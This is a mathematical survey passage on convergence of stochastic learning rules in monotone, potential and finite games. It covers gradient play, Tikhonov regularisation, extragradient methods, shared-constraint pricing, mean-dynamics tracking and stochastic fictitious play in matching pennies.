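The standard example is the bilinear game u_1 = −x_1x_2 and u_2 = x_1x_2. With actions between −1 and 1, this is matching pennies, where x_i is player i's probability of heads minus the probability of tails. The only equilibrium is (0, 0).

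The payoff gradient is v(x) = (−x_2, x_1), which is always perpendicular to x. Without noise or limits on the actions, gradient play moves from (x_1, x_2) to (x_1 − γ_n x_2, x_2 + γ_n x_1). Squaring and adding gives the new squared distance to the equilibrium:

D_{n+1} = (1 + γ_n²)D_n.

Each step follows the tangent of a circle around the equilibrium and ends slightly outside that circle. With γ_n = 1/n, step n multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 1/n². The product of these factors is about 3.68, so the distance grows by a factor of about 1.92. These shrinking steps keep the distance bounded but never reduce it.

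Play also never stops turning, because the angle covered in round n is about 1/n and these angles add up to infinity. The first lap takes about 400 rounds, and the second ends near round 210,000. Someone who watched a few thousand late rounds could easily mistake this slow turning for convergence to a profile that is not an equilibrium.

Averaging past actions helps here only if the weights are right. The plain average also keeps circling (0, 0), at about 71% of the actions' distance from it, because each lap lasts hundreds of times longer than all earlier laps combined and so dominates the average. An average that weights each action by its step size converges to (0, 0), because the gradients multiplied by their step sizes sum to the total displacement x_{n+1} − x_1, which stays bounded, while the sum of the weights grows without limit.

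Noise with conditional mean zero slightly increases the expected squared distance, by γ_n²E_n‖w_n‖². If the noise is i.i.d. with finite variance, play approaches a circle whose radius is random and positive with probability one.

Most of the distance-based proof still holds, including the Robbins–Siegmund lemma, so the distance to equilibrium converges. The last step fails because a vanishing pull toward equilibrium no longer implies that play is close to it. In the bilinear game, the pull is zero at every profile, so the distance can converge to a positive limit.

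### A vanishing pull towards a fixed point

Tikhonov regularisation makes a monotone game strongly monotone by subtracting (ε/2)‖x_i‖² from each player's payoff, where ε > 0. This changes the payoff gradient from v(x) to v(x) − εx. The new game is strongly monotone with μ = ε, so it has a single equilibrium y(ε). As ε tends to zero, y(ε) approaches the equilibrium of the original game closest to the origin.

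The contribution game of the previous section, in which two players want their contributions to add up to 6, shows the effect. With the extra term, each player contributes 6/(2 + ε) in equilibrium, which is 2 for ε = 1 and about 2.86 for ε = 0.1. As ε goes to 0, each contribution tends to 3, so the method selects the equal split among all possible splits of the 6.

The classical procedure solves one regularised game after another, each with a smaller ε, and so needs an inner loop for every game. Koshal, Nedić and Shanbhag (2010), in *Single Timescale Regularized Stochastic Approximation Schemes for Monotone Nash games under Uncertainty*, removed the inner loop by lowering ε in every round:

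x_{n+1} = Π(x_n + γ_n(v(x_n) + w_n − ε_n x_n)).

In the bilinear game without noise, this rule multiplies the squared distance by

(1 − γ_nε_n)² + γ_n² = 1 − 2γ_nε_n + γ_n²(1 + ε_n²).

The pull contributes −2γ_nε_n and the tangential overshoot contributes about γ_n². The pull outweighs the overshoot if ε_n shrinks more slowly than γ_n, and it brings play all the way to the equilibrium if Σγ_nε_n = ∞. With γ_n = n^−a and ε_n = n^−b, Koshal and colleagues require a > b and a + b < 1. They also assume that Σγ_n²E_n‖w_n‖² is finite, so noise of constant variance adds the condition a > ½. The exponents a = 0.6 and b = 0.3 meet all these conditions.

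Progress is slow because the pull that counteracts the noise weakens over time. With those exponents and noise of variance ν², the mean squared distance in the bilinear game after n rounds is roughly ν²/(2n^0.3). It is about 0.07ν² after 1,000 rounds and 0.008ν² after a million.

The proof measures the distance from play to a moving target, the equilibrium y_n of the game regularised with ε_n. In each round play moves towards y_n, and the expected squared distance shrinks by a factor of roughly 1 − 2γ_nε_n, apart from terms proportional to γ_n². The target then moves by at most a constant times (ε_{n−1} − ε_n)/ε_n, a ratio of about b/n when ε_n = n^−b. The condition a + b < 1 ensures that the shrinking outweighs the target's movement, so the distance tends to zero with probability 1. Since y_n tends to the least-norm equilibrium, play does too. The proof requires a Lipschitz payoff gradient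 and at least one equilibrium, but not bounded action sets.

The limit does not depend on the starting point or the noise, whereas plain gradient play in the contribution game ends at a random split. But the equilibrium nearest the origin may have no particular appeal. Tatarenko and Hacker (2026), in *Tikhonov regularization for monotone v-GNE problems with non-linear constraints*, point out that a pull towards any other reference point selects the equilibrium nearest to that point instead. For example, the two contributors end at (5, 1) if they are pulled towards (4, 0).

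Koshal and colleagues also let the players choose their own step sizes, within a limit. The largest step may exceed the smallest by a proportion of at most ε_n(1 − c)/(4L), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With L = 1, c = ½ and ε_n = 0.1, that is 1.25%. In a strongly monotone game the permitted difference depends on μ/L and stays constant, but here ε_n replaces μ, so the permitted difference shrinks to zero over time. A constant ratio between the players' steps is still harmless, because the reweighted distance from the previous section cancels it.

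### Looking ahead before moving

The extragradient method, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, leaves the payoffs alone and changes where the players measure the gradient. They first take a trial step and then return to where they were. From there they move along the gradient observed at the trial profile:

x′_n = x_n + γ_n v̂(x_n), x_{n+1} = x_n + γ_n v̂(x′_n).

If the players of the bilinear game start at (1, 0) and the step is ½, plain gradient play takes them to (1, 0.5), which increases their squared distance from the equilibrium at the origin from 1 to 1.25. The extragradient method uses (1, 0.5) only as a trial profile. The gradient there is (−0.5, 1), so the players move from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.5), and the squared distance falls to 0.8125. The distance falls because play rotates around the equilibrium, so the gradient at the trial profile points partly inwards when applied from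 the starting point.

This works as long as the players observe exact gradients. Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that the failure returns once observations are random, and Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020), in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*, showed why. They gave player 1's gradient estimates an independent error of variance σ² and left player 2's exact. The mean squared distance in the bilinear game then obeys

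E[D_{n+1}] = (1 − γ_n² + γ_n⁴)E[D_n] + (1 + γ_n²)γ_n²σ².

Both the inward pull and the noise are proportional to γ_n². If Σγ_n² is finite, the total pull over all rounds is also finite and is too small to bring play to the equilibrium. If Σγ_n² is infinite, as with steps of 1/√n, the total pull and the total noise are both infinite, and the mean squared distance to the equilibrium tends to σ². So no sequence of step sizes makes play converge to the equilibrium, however small the variance.

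Hsieh and colleagues solved it by using two step sizes, a larger one γ_n for the trial step and a smaller one η_n for the actual update:

x′_n = x_n + γ_n v̂(x_n), x_{n+1} = x_n + η_n v̂(x′_n).

In the bilinear game, the squared distance is now multiplied by 1 − 2γ_nη_n + η_n² + γ_n²η_n², and the noise adds η_n²(1 + γ_n²)σ². The pull is proportional to γ_nη_n and the noise to η_n², so the ratio of pull to noise grows without bound if η_n/γ_n tends to zero. For example, with γ_n = n^−1/3 and η_n = n^−2/3, the mean squared distance is about 0.07σ² after 1,000 rounds and continues to fall.

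The method also repairs the distance-based proof for monotone games in general. The look-ahead contributes a decrease of roughly γ_nη_n‖v(x_n)‖² to the squared distance. When actions are unrestricted, v(x) is zero only at an equilibrium, so a vanishing decrease now does imply that play is near one. The step sizes must satisfy

Σγ_nη_n = ∞, Ση_n² finite, and Σγ_n²η_n finite.

The last of these conditions comes from the trial step. The error in that step has mean zero, but it moves the profile at which the players take their second measurement. The second gradient is therefore correlated with the first error, which can push play outwards by an amount proportional to γ_n²η_n. (In the bilinear game this effect is zero, because the gradient is perpendicular to any displacement.) If the trial step is n^−r and the update step is n^−s, the conditions become r + s ≤ 1, s > ½ and 2r + s > 1. The exponents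 cannot be equal, because the first condition would then require s ≤ ½ and the second requires s > ½. The update step must have the larger exponent, but a sentence in the paper's section on experiments gives the exponents the wrong way round.

Under these conditions, and with γ_n below a bound that depends on the Lipschitz constant and the noise, play converges almost surely to an equilibrium. The noise may grow in proportion to the distance from equilibrium. Hsieh and colleagues believed this to be the first almost-sure result for stochastic gradient methods that doesn't require a strictly positive pull. That is true only if regularised methods are excluded, because Koshal and colleagues had used one for merely monotone games ten years earlier. The newer theorem proves convergence without altering the payoffs. It also applies to some games that are not monotone, because it requires only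 ⟨v(x), x − x*⟩ ≤ 0 for every profile x and every equilibrium x*. But it assumes unrestricted actions, so it does not cover firms with capacity limits.

### Averaging over growing samples

Increasing the sample size each round, which allows constant steps in co-coercive games, can also keep noise from overwhelming the pull toward equilibrium in merely monotone games. Averaging S_n independent draws in round n reduces the variance of the estimate from ν² to ν²/S_n, so the total effect of the noise is proportional to Σ1/S_n. This sum is finite if S_n grows like n^{1+δ} for some δ > 0.

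Extragradient with equal steps converges in merely monotone games when the samples grow in this way, but each round needs two gradient estimates and two projections. Franci and Grammatico (2022), in *Stochastic Generalized Nash Equilibrium-Seeking in Merely Monotone Games*, which they first circulated as a 2020 preprint, proposed a method that needs one of each. It adapts the golden ratio algorithm that Malitsky had developed for problems without noise. Each player keeps a running average x̄ of its own past actions and starts every step from there:

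x̄_n = (1 − δ)x_n + δx̄_{n−1}, x_{n+1} = Π(x̄_n + αv̂(x_n)).

This is called the relaxed forward–backward method. The weight δ lies between the inverse of the golden ratio (about 0.618) and 1, and the constant step α must stay below a bound that depends on the Lipschitz constant.

The average helps because the mean of recent positions on a circle lies inside the circle, so starting from it cancels the outward drift of the tangential step. With δ = 0.62 and α = 0.25, the squared distance to equilibrium in the noiseless bilinear game shrinks by about 2% per round. For small steps, it shrinks by a fraction of about 0.33α² per round.

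That figure is also why the method needs so many draws. A single draw per round would add noise proportional to α², the same order as the reduction, and extragradient with equal steps fails for the same reason. Shrinking the steps would not help, because the noise and the reduction would shrink at the same rate.

Franci and Grammatico prove convergence with one draw per round and shrinking steps, but only under an assumption called the cut property. It requires that whenever the pull towards an equilibrium is zero at some profile, that profile is also an equilibrium. Strictly monotone and co-coercive games have this property but the bilinear game does not, so the one-draw theorem does not extend to merely monotone games in general.

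One test of the relaxed method used a bilinear game in which random factors with mean 1 multiply the actions in the payoff gradient. The relaxed method converged with fewer gradient evaluations than extragradient, and the plain forward–backward method, which is gradient play with growing samples, did not converge. The test is somewhat favourable, because noise that multiplies the actions disappears at the equilibrium (0, 0), while noise from a demand shock would remain.

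### Games with shared constraints

So far each player has had its own feasible set. Suppose instead that the two firms ship their goods through one pipeline with room for 4 units, so that x_1 + x_2 ≤ 4. The amount firm 1 can ship now depends on how much firm 2 ships. A generalised Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no player can gain by deviating alone, given the limits that the others' actions impose.

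Such games often have many equilibria. When the pipeline is full, firm i's payoff gradient is 9 − 2x_i − x_j = 5 − x_i, which is at least 1. Both firms would like to expand but have no room to, so every split of the 4 units is an equilibrium. Most algorithms look for a variational equilibrium, which satisfies the variational inequality over the whole shared feasible set. In this example it is (2, 2), where an extra unit of capacity is worth 3 to each firm. At (1, 3), an extra unit is worth 4 to firm 1 and only 2 to firm 2. A variational equilibrium is thus one that a single price for capacity can support.

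Firms cannot project onto the shared set separately, because each would need to know the other's quantity. The usual solution is to introduce the price explicitly. Each firm pays λ per unit, so its payoff gradient becomes v_i − λ, and the price follows

λ_{n+1} = max(0, λ_n + γ_n(x_1 + x_2 − 4)).

The price rises when the pipeline is overbooked and falls when it has spare capacity. At (1, 3) with a price of 3, firm 1 gains by expanding and firm 2 gains by contracting, which moves them towards (2, 2).

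The price λ makes the problem merely monotone even when the original game is strongly monotone. The price acts as a third player with payoff gradient x_1 + x_2 − 4. In the monotonicity condition, the effect of the price on the firms cancels the effect of the firms on the price, just as the two players' terms cancel in the bilinear game. Only the firms' own term remains, and it does not depend on λ. Franci and Grammatico (2020), in *Stochastic generalized Nash equilibrium seeking under partial-decision information*, identify this loss of strong monotonicity as a main difficulty of shared constraints. Without strong monotonicity, the standard convergence guarantee no longer applies, though play may still converge in particular games.

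Most existing almost-sure convergence theorems rely on growing samples. *Distributed Forward–Backward algorithms for stochastic generalized Nash equilibrium seeking* (Franci and Grammatico, 2020) requires a co-coercive game as well as growing samples for the plain forward–backward method. For its relaxed method, the game need only be monotone with a Lipschitz payoff gradient. Each player keeps its own copy of the price and compares it with its neighbours' copies on a communication network. If the network is connected, the copies come to agree and play converges almost surely to a variational equilibrium.

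Franci and Grammatico left open whether one draw per round can also guarantee almost-sure convergence in monotone games with shared constraints. Koshal and colleagues' theorem does not answer this as it stands, because they state it for games in which every player has a separate feasible set. Later papers come close without supplying the missing theorem:

- Alizadeh, Jalilzadeh and Yousefian (2023), in *Randomized Lagrangian Stochastic Approximation for Large-Scale Constrained Stochastic Nash Games*, use one draw per round in merely monotone games and update the price of one randomly chosen constraint at a time. They bound the expected error and the expected violation of the constraints, which does not imply almost-sure convergence.
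- Tao, Iannelli and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity guarantees for risk-neutral generalized Nash equilibrium problems*, take a large sample only periodically and cheap ones in between. Their almost-sure result needs strong monotonicity, and in merely monotone games they bound the expected error of an average of past actions.
- Tatarenko and Hacker combine Tikhonov regularisation with curved shared constraints. In each round they replace one randomly chosen constraint by a linear approximation and project onto that. Play converges in mean square to the least-norm variational equilibrium, but the players observe exact gradients and the only randomness is the choice of constraint.

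The older paper *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in a Class of Convex Games* (2017) gives almost-sure convergence for players who observe only their own payoffs, but under the stronger assumption that the game has a strictly concave potential (in the sign convention used here).

For linear constraints, however, Koshal and colleagues' theorem gives a positive answer if the price is treated as a player. Each player in the enlarged game has its own feasible set, which for the price is λ ≥ 0. The game is monotone because the cross terms cancel, and its payoff gradient is Lipschitz because the price enters linearly. The theorem allows unbounded sets, so the price needs no upper limit. If the firms subtract ε_n x_i from their gradient estimates and the price rule subtracts ε_nλ_n, the theorem applies with a single draw per round. Quantities and price then converge almost surely, and the limiting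 quantities form a variational equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to local copies of the price.

This argument has limits. With curved constraints, the enlarged payoff gradient contains the price multiplied by the slope of the constraint, and Tatarenko and Hacker note that this product is not Lipschitz when the price is unbounded. If the constraints are smooth and the action sets bounded, capping the price solves the problem, but the players must know an upper bound on the equilibrium price in advance. The quantities also satisfy the shared constraint only in the limit, which is a problem when exceeding it during play could cause damage, as with a pipeline's capacity. The argument is also specific to regularisation. The relaxed forward–backward method with one draw per round already fails in the bilinear game, which has no shared constraints.

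### What the methods ask of the players

In a market, each draw is a period of trading, so the number of draws determines how long the firms must wait. Under Tikhonov regularisation, the firms change their quantities after every period. Under extragradient, a round takes two periods, because a firm can observe the gradient at the trial profile only if its rival makes the trial move at the same time. Both firms must also remember the quantities they return to.

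Growing samples require many more draws. If S_n = n^1.1, the first 1,000 rounds use about 950,000 draws, and the firms must hold their quantities fixed for about 2,000 periods in the thousandth round alone.

| Method | Draws per round | Coordination | Guarantee in merely monotone games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient play | 1 | similar step sizes | none; play can circle forever |
| Tikhonov regularisation | 1 | common weights ε_n; steps that become equal or keep a fixed ratio | almost sure, to the least-norm equilibrium |
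| Extragradient, equal steps | 2 | simultaneous trial moves | none under persistent noise |
| Extragradient, larger trial step | 2 | simultaneous trial moves and two common step sequences | almost sure, to some equilibrium, if actions are unrestricted |
| Relaxed forward–backward | slightly more than n in round n | actions held fixed during sampling; constant steps below a known bound | almost sure, including shared constraints |
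| Randomised Lagrangian method | 1 | common step sizes and prices for the constraints | bounds on expected error, including shared constraints |

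## Proofs that follow a limiting differential equation

The proofs so far measure how far play is from an equilibrium, so they need a pull towards that equilibrium from every other profile. Many games have no such pull, for instance potential games with several equilibria. Another way to prove convergence is to find where the solutions of the mean dynamics lead and show that noisy play ends up in the same places. The mean dynamics are the differential equation that remains when the noise disappears and the steps shrink to zero. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin (2005), in *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions*, credit the method to Ljung (1977).

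### Tracking the mean dynamics

When actions are unconstrained, the mean dynamics of gradient play is dx/dt = v(x). Round n is a step of length γ_n along this equation, plus noise, so it corresponds to time τ_n = γ_1 + … + γ_n. Joining successive profiles by straight lines turns play into a continuous path. Since Σγ_n = ∞, τ_n grows without bound. With steps of 1/n, τ_n is roughly ln n, so it increases by about one between rounds 1,000 and 2,718 and by about one again between rounds 2,718 and 7,389.

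The noise averages out within such a window. If the errors are independent with variance σ², their total effect between rounds 1,000 and 2,718 has a standard deviation of about 0.025σ. For an equally long window that starts at round 100,000, it is 0.0025σ. An early error can grow before the window ends, but by a factor of at most e^(LT), where T is the length of the window and L is the Lipschitz constant of v. This bound is the same for every window of length T, so the total effect of the errors still shrinks in later windows.

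Suppose an exact solution of the differential equation starts from the current profile at time t. For any fixed T, the largest gap between play and this solution over the next T units of time tends to zero as t grows. A path with this property is an asymptotic pseudotrajectory, a notion that *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (Benaïm, 1999) made central to the method. The comparison uses a new solution for each t. Over an infinite time, small errors may carry play from one solution to another, so play need not stay near any single solution.

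Tracking needs weaker conditions on the step sizes than the distance-based proof did. If the q-th moments of the noise are bounded for some q ≥ 2, Benaïm and colleagues require only that the steps tend to zero and that Σγ_n^(1+q/2) is finite. For q = 4, steps of 1/√n satisfy this, although their squares have an infinite sum. If the noise is bounded, any steps that shrink faster than 1/log n suffice.

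### Where bounded play can end up

In 1996, Michel Benaïm and Morris Hirsch proved that the limit points of a bounded asymptotic pseudotrajectory form an internally chain transitive set of the mean dynamics. A closed and bounded set is internally chain transitive if any of its points can be reached from any other by following solutions inside the set and making small jumps between them. This must be possible however small the jumps have to be and however long each solution has to be followed between jumps. Equivalently, every point of the set lies on a solution that stays in the set for all past and future time, and no smaller part of the set attracts all nearby solutions in the set.

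Single rest points and closed orbits are internally chain transitive. A path from an unstable rest point to a stable one is not, because a small jump away from the unstable point can lead to the stable one, but no sequence of small jumps leads back.

The jumps matter because noise can take the process along paths that no exact solution follows. *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2002) gives the example of motion around a circle that is clockwise except at one rest point. Every solution ends at the rest point, but a small shock there can push the process past it and start another lap, so the whole circle is internally chain transitive. The paper concludes that the noisy process visits every part of the circle infinitely often, but whether it does depends on how fast the steps shrink. If the speed near the rest point is proportional to the squared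 distance from it and the steps are 1/n, the distance shrinks like 1/log n while the remaining noise is only of order 1/√n, so the process eventually settles at the rest point. Some of the limits that the theorem allows may therefore never occur.

In the bilinear game of the previous section, the solutions are circles around (0, 0), and each circle is internally chain transitive. The theorem is therefore consistent with the circling of gradient play in that game.

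Boundedness needs a separate proof because play can follow the mean dynamics closely over finite windows and still drift off to infinity, with no limit points. Much of the literature assumed boundedness, as Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out, even though nobody can verify it from the payoff functions.

### One framework for many learning rules

Mertikopoulos and colleagues apply the method to a whole family of rules at once. Their regularised Robbins–Monro template is

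Y_{n+1} = Y_n + γ_n v̂_n, X_{n+1} = Q(Y_{n+1}).

Here Y is a running total of the players' gradient estimates, each weighted by its step size, and the mirror map Q converts this total into feasible actions. For each player, Q(y) is the action x that maximises ⟨y, x⟩ − h(x), where h is a strongly convex penalty called the regulariser. Different choices of h give different learning rules.

| Feasible actions | Mirror map | Learning rule | Mean dynamics of the actions |
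|---|---|---|---|
| all real numbers or vectors | Q(y) = y | gradient play | dx/dt = v(x) |
| probabilities over a finite set | proportional to e^y | exponential weights | each probability grows at the rate by which its action's payoff exceeds the player's average (replicator dynamics) |
| positive numbers | Q(y) = e^y | dampened gradient method | dx_i/dt = x_i v_i(x) |

With h(x) = ‖x‖²/2, Q picks the feasible action nearest to y. This resembles the projected rule from the section on strictly monotone games, except that the total Y continues to accumulate gradients after the action reaches its limit. When both firms produce at their capacity of 2 units, each has a payoff gradient of 3, so Y grows while output stays at 2. If demand collapses after a firm's Y has reached 5, the firm does not reduce output until Y has fallen by 3, whereas under the projected rule it would do so at once.

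The gradient estimate has three parts:

v̂_n = v(X_n) + U_n + b_n.

U_n is martingale-difference noise and b_n is the bias, the expected error given the past. Including b_n lets the template cover methods that measure the gradient away from current play. In the extragradient method, the bias is proportional to the trial step. For players who estimate gradients from their own payoffs alone, smaller trial moves reduce the bias but amplify the noise.

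If the bias tends to zero and the noise satisfies the tracking condition, every such rule with the same mirror map has the same mean dynamics, dy/dt = v(Q(y)). The benefit of looking ahead therefore disappears in the limit, which is why looking ahead with equal, square-summable steps doesn't stop the circling in the bilinear game. But extragradient with a larger trial step reaches the equilibrium even though it has the same mean dynamics. Its inward pulls are negligible over any fixed window of time but add up to infinity over all windows, so a proof based only on the mean dynamics can't account for them.

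The differential equation cannot in general be written for the actions alone, because the current action may not determine what happens next. For a single player with payoff x and actions between 0 and 1, the totals y = 0 and y = −1 both give the action 0. The action starts rising immediately from y = 0, but only after one unit of time from y = −1. This problem disappears if Q always returns actions in the interior of the feasible set, as exponential weights do.

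The framework also needs Y to stay bounded, and bounded action sets do not ensure this, as the firms at their capacity limit show. Mertikopoulos and colleagues derive boundedness from a property of the game that they call subcoercivity. There must be a closed and bounded set K inside the interior of the action sets and a point p in K such that

⟨v(x), x − p⟩ ≤ 0 for every feasible profile x outside K.

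Outside K, the payoff gradient must never point away from p. If each firm can make up to 4 units, this condition holds with p = (3, 3). If the limit is 2 units, the condition fails because both firms want to move towards the edge near (2, 2). The bilinear game satisfies the condition with p = (0, 0) because the inner product is always zero there.

The proof of boundedness uses a function E of Y that grows in proportion to the distance from p when that distance is large (for Q(y) = y). The squared distance would not work as well, because the bias could then add an amount that itself grows with the distance. Outside a bounded region the gradient never raises E, and the remaining errors have a finite total if

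Σγ_n B_n, Σγ_n²σ_n² and Σγ_n²M_n² are finite,

where B_n bounds the size of the bias, σ_n² the variance of the noise and M_n² the mean square of the whole estimate. The martingale convergence theorem then implies that E converges with probability 1, so Y stays bounded. For unbiased estimates with bounded variance, these conditions reduce to the usual one on Σγ_n². The freedom to use steps of 1/√n is therefore lost again, unless boundedness comes from elsewhere.

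### Potential games and strictly convex-concave games

In a potential game with mean dynamics dx/dt = v(x), the potential Φ satisfies dΦ/dt = ‖v(x)‖², so it rises everywhere except at rest points. If a chain of solution segments joined by small jumps returns to its starting point, the jumps must cancel the gains in Φ along the segments, and they are normally too small to do so. Play should therefore converge only to rest points.

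This argument has a gap, because many small jumps could add up along a long line of rest points where the potential changes slowly. Hofbauer and Sandholm warn that a function that rises along every solution is not enough, and cite counterexamples. Benaïm and colleagues close the gap by requiring that the function's values at the rest points contain no interval. By Sard's theorem, this condition holds if the function is smooth enough.

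For subcoercive potential games, Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that play converges almost surely to a connected set of critical points. If the potential is concave, these points are Nash equilibria. They omit from their statement the condition on the potential's values, which matters only when the potential is not concave. The result requires Q to return interior actions and the step sizes to be proportional to 1/n^p for ½ < p ≤ 1.

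This result covers some games that the theorems for monotone games do not. Suppose two players with actions between −2 and 2 each receive the payoff x_1x_2 − x_1⁴/4 − x_2⁴/4. This game is not monotone, and its equilibria are (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, 0). The game is subcoercive with p = (0, 0), and its three critical points are isolated, so play converges almost surely to one of them, depending on the starting point and the shocks.

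The other almost-sure result covers two-player zero-sum games in which each player's payoff is strictly concave in their own action. These are called strictly convex-concave games in the zero-sum literature, because one player minimises what the other maximises. Play converges to the equilibrium x* if x* lies in the interior. These games are strictly monotone, so the squared distance to x* shrinks along every solution of dx/dt = v(x).

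### Equilibria that attract play from nearby

An equilibrium may attract play only from its neighbourhood. Mertikopoulos and colleagues treat an equilibrium x* as variationally stable if

⟨v(x), x − x*⟩ < 0 for all x ≠ x* in some neighbourhood of x*.

In a strictly monotone game this holds for all feasible profiles, and convergence is then almost sure from any starting point. The theorem also covers equilibria on the boundary, which subcoercivity excludes. Its proof replaces the squared distance by the quantity

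F(y) = h(x*) + max_x {⟨y, x⟩ − h(x)} − ⟨y, x*⟩.

With Q(y) = y, this quantity is half the squared distance to x*. With other mirror maps, it can tend to zero while Y goes to infinity, as must happen for the firms at their capacity limit. For every mirror map, its rate of change along the mean dynamics is ⟨v(x), x − x*⟩.

When the inequality holds only near x*, a run of bad shocks can push play out of the neighbourhood, possibly for good, so convergence is guaranteed only with high probability. With steps of γ/n^p, for any η > 0, play that starts close enough to x* converges to it with probability at least 1 − η if γ is small enough. How close it must start does not depend on η. Both the total variance of the noise and the bound on the probability of escape are proportional to γ², so steps 10 times smaller make the bound 100 times smaller.

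For example, in the earlier game where both players receive x_1x_2, the inner product at the equilibrium (1, 1) is x_2(x_1 − 1) + x_1(x_2 − 1). This is negative whenever both actions are positive, except at (1, 1). So players who start with positive actions and take small steps will very probably reach (1, 1), though enough bad luck could take them to (−1, −1).

In a finite game, a profile of action probabilities is variationally stable exactly when it is a strict equilibrium, one where each player would lose by deviating. Exponential weights therefore converge locally to strict equilibria with high probability. But strict equilibria are always pure, since a player who mixes must be indifferent between the actions in the mixture, so this result doesn't cover games like matching pennies.

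### Stochastic fictitious play

When players use ordinary fictitious play in matching pennies, the frequencies of their past actions provably converge to one half. But each player alternates between ever longer runs of heads and tails. In *Learning Mixed Equilibria* (working paper 1992, journal article 1993), Fudenberg and Kreps objected that such players have not learned to play a mixed equilibrium. The players' choices never settle down, and the record of play can show correlations even though they choose independently.

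The alternative that Fudenberg and Kreps proposed goes back to John Harsanyi's 1973 interpretation of mixed strategies. In every round, each player's payoffs receive a small random shock that only that player sees. Given the shock, one action is strictly best, so the player doesn't need to randomise. The choice looks random to the opponent, who doesn't know the shock. For example, a player chooses heads with probability 0.7 if the shocks make heads the better action 70% of the time.

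In stochastic fictitious play, a player's beliefs are thus the frequencies of the opponents' past actions, as though the opponents drew their actions from a fixed distribution. The shocks are independent across rounds and always have the same distribution. Write z_n for the list of everyone's past frequencies after n rounds, and a_{n+1} for the next actions, with a 1 for each action played and a 0 for each of the others. A frequency is an average, so

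z_{n+1} = z_n + (a_{n+1} − z_n)/(n + 1).

Let B(z) be the list of probabilities with which the players choose their actions when the past frequencies are z. B is a smoothed best response: the action with the highest expected payoff is usually the most likely, but the others have a chance too. Splitting a_{n+1} into its mean and the rest gives

z_{n+1} = z_n + (1/(n + 1)) × [B(z_n) − z_n + (a_{n+1} − B(z_n))].

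This is a Robbins–Monro rule. The last bracket is martingale-difference noise because the new shocks are independent of the past. Nobody chooses the step size 1/(n + 1), which comes from the averaging itself. Boundedness is free, since frequencies lie between 0 and 1. The mean dynamics is

dz/dt = B(z) − z.

At a rest point, each player's action probabilities are the smoothed best response to the other players' probabilities. Fudenberg and Kreps call such a point a Nash distribution. It is an equilibrium of the perturbed game, in which everyone's payoffs include the shocks, and it generally differs from the equilibrium of the original game.

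### Matching pennies with logit responses

The most common smoothed best response is logit choice, where the probability of an action is proportional to exp(expected payoff/η). It arises when the payoff shocks are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution, and η measures their size. The choice is close to an exact best response when η is small and close to uniformly random when η is large.

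Matching pennies is the bilinear game u_1 = −x_1x_2 and u_2 = x_1x_2 of the previous section, in which player 1 wants the coins to differ and player 2 wants them to match. Let z_i now stand for player i's past frequency of heads minus that of tails. Against z_2, player 1 expects −z_2 from heads and z_2 from tails. The logit formula then gives player 1 a mean action of −tanh(z_2/η), and player 2 a mean action of tanh(z_1/η). The mean dynamics are

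dz_1/dt = −tanh(z_2/η) − z_1 and dz_2/dt = tanh(z_1/η) − z_2.

Suppose η = ½ and, after ten rounds, player 1 has chosen heads seven times and player 2 five times, so z_1 = 0.4 and z_2 = 0. Player 1 is indifferent between the two sides and chooses heads with probability ½. Player 2 chooses heads with probability 0.83, because tanh(0.8) = 0.66. In round 11, therefore, z_1 falls by 0.036 on average and z_2 rises by 0.060 on average. If player 1 chooses tails and player 2 chooses heads, z_1 becomes 3/11 = 0.27 and z_2 becomes 1/11 = 0.09.

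The only rest point is (0, 0). If z_1 were positive, the second equation would require a positive z_2, and the first would then require a negative z_1. To show that solutions approach this point, Fudenberg and Kreps compare the dynamics with a companion system in which each player's own term (here −z_1 or −z_2) keeps its equilibrium value. In this example the companion system is

dz_1/dt = −tanh(z_2/η) and dz_2/dt = tanh(z_1/η).

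Its solutions are closed curves around (0, 0), on each of which the function

L(z) = η ln cosh(z_1/η) + η ln cosh(z_2/η)

is constant. Along the true dynamics, L changes at the rate −z_1 tanh(z_1/η) − z_2 tanh(z_2/η), which is negative everywhere except at (0, 0). Solutions therefore cross the closed curves inwards and spiral towards the equilibrium. Near it, a lap takes 2πη units of time. With η = ½ that is about 3.14, so the number of completed rounds multiplies by 23 during every lap.

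Gradient play circles forever in this game, whereas stochastic fictitious play converges. The difference comes from the −z terms, which average new actions with old ones and so pull the frequencies inwards. Behaviour converges along with beliefs because the choice probabilities depend continuously on the frequencies. In the long run, both players choose heads with probability close to ½ in every round. For large n, the variance of each z_i is about 1/n, the same as if the players had always tossed fair coins.

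By symmetry, the perturbed game here has the same equilibrium as the original one. The two equilibria differ if player 1 earns 4 instead of 1 for playing heads against tails. In the original game's equilibrium, player 1 then chooses heads with probability 0.5 and player 2 with probability 5/7, or about 0.714. With logit choice and η = 1, stochastic fictitious play converges to probabilities of about 0.637 and 0.634. With η = 0.1, the limits are 0.523 and 0.713. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove more generally that if the shocks shrink to zero and the corresponding rest points converge, their limit is a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

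### Games with two players and two actions

Fudenberg and Kreps proved almost-sure convergence for two-player games in which each player has two actions and the only Nash equilibrium is fully mixed. Matching pennies is the main example. Their theorem assumes bounded shocks, so it does not strictly cover logit choice. They proved most of the result directly because L is not always smooth enough for the general theorems available at the time.

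Kaniovski and Young's *Learning Dynamics in Games with Stochastic Perturbations* (1994) studies two populations of agents who respond to each other's past actions. Agents may know only some of those actions, their payoffs vary, and they sometimes make unexplained mistakes. When each side has two actions and the perturbations are small, play converges almost surely to a point near a stable Nash equilibrium, which may be pure or mixed.

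*Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games* (Benaïm and Hirsch, 1999) gives a general argument for this class. It assumes only that B is Lipschitz continuous, so the equilibrium need not be unique and the shocks need not be small. Each player has two actions, so two numbers describe the players' past frequencies, and the mean dynamics move points within a square. A player's best response depends only on the opponent's frequency, so the divergence of the vector field B(z) − z is exactly −2. Over time t, the flow therefore multiplies the area of any region of the square by e^(−2t).

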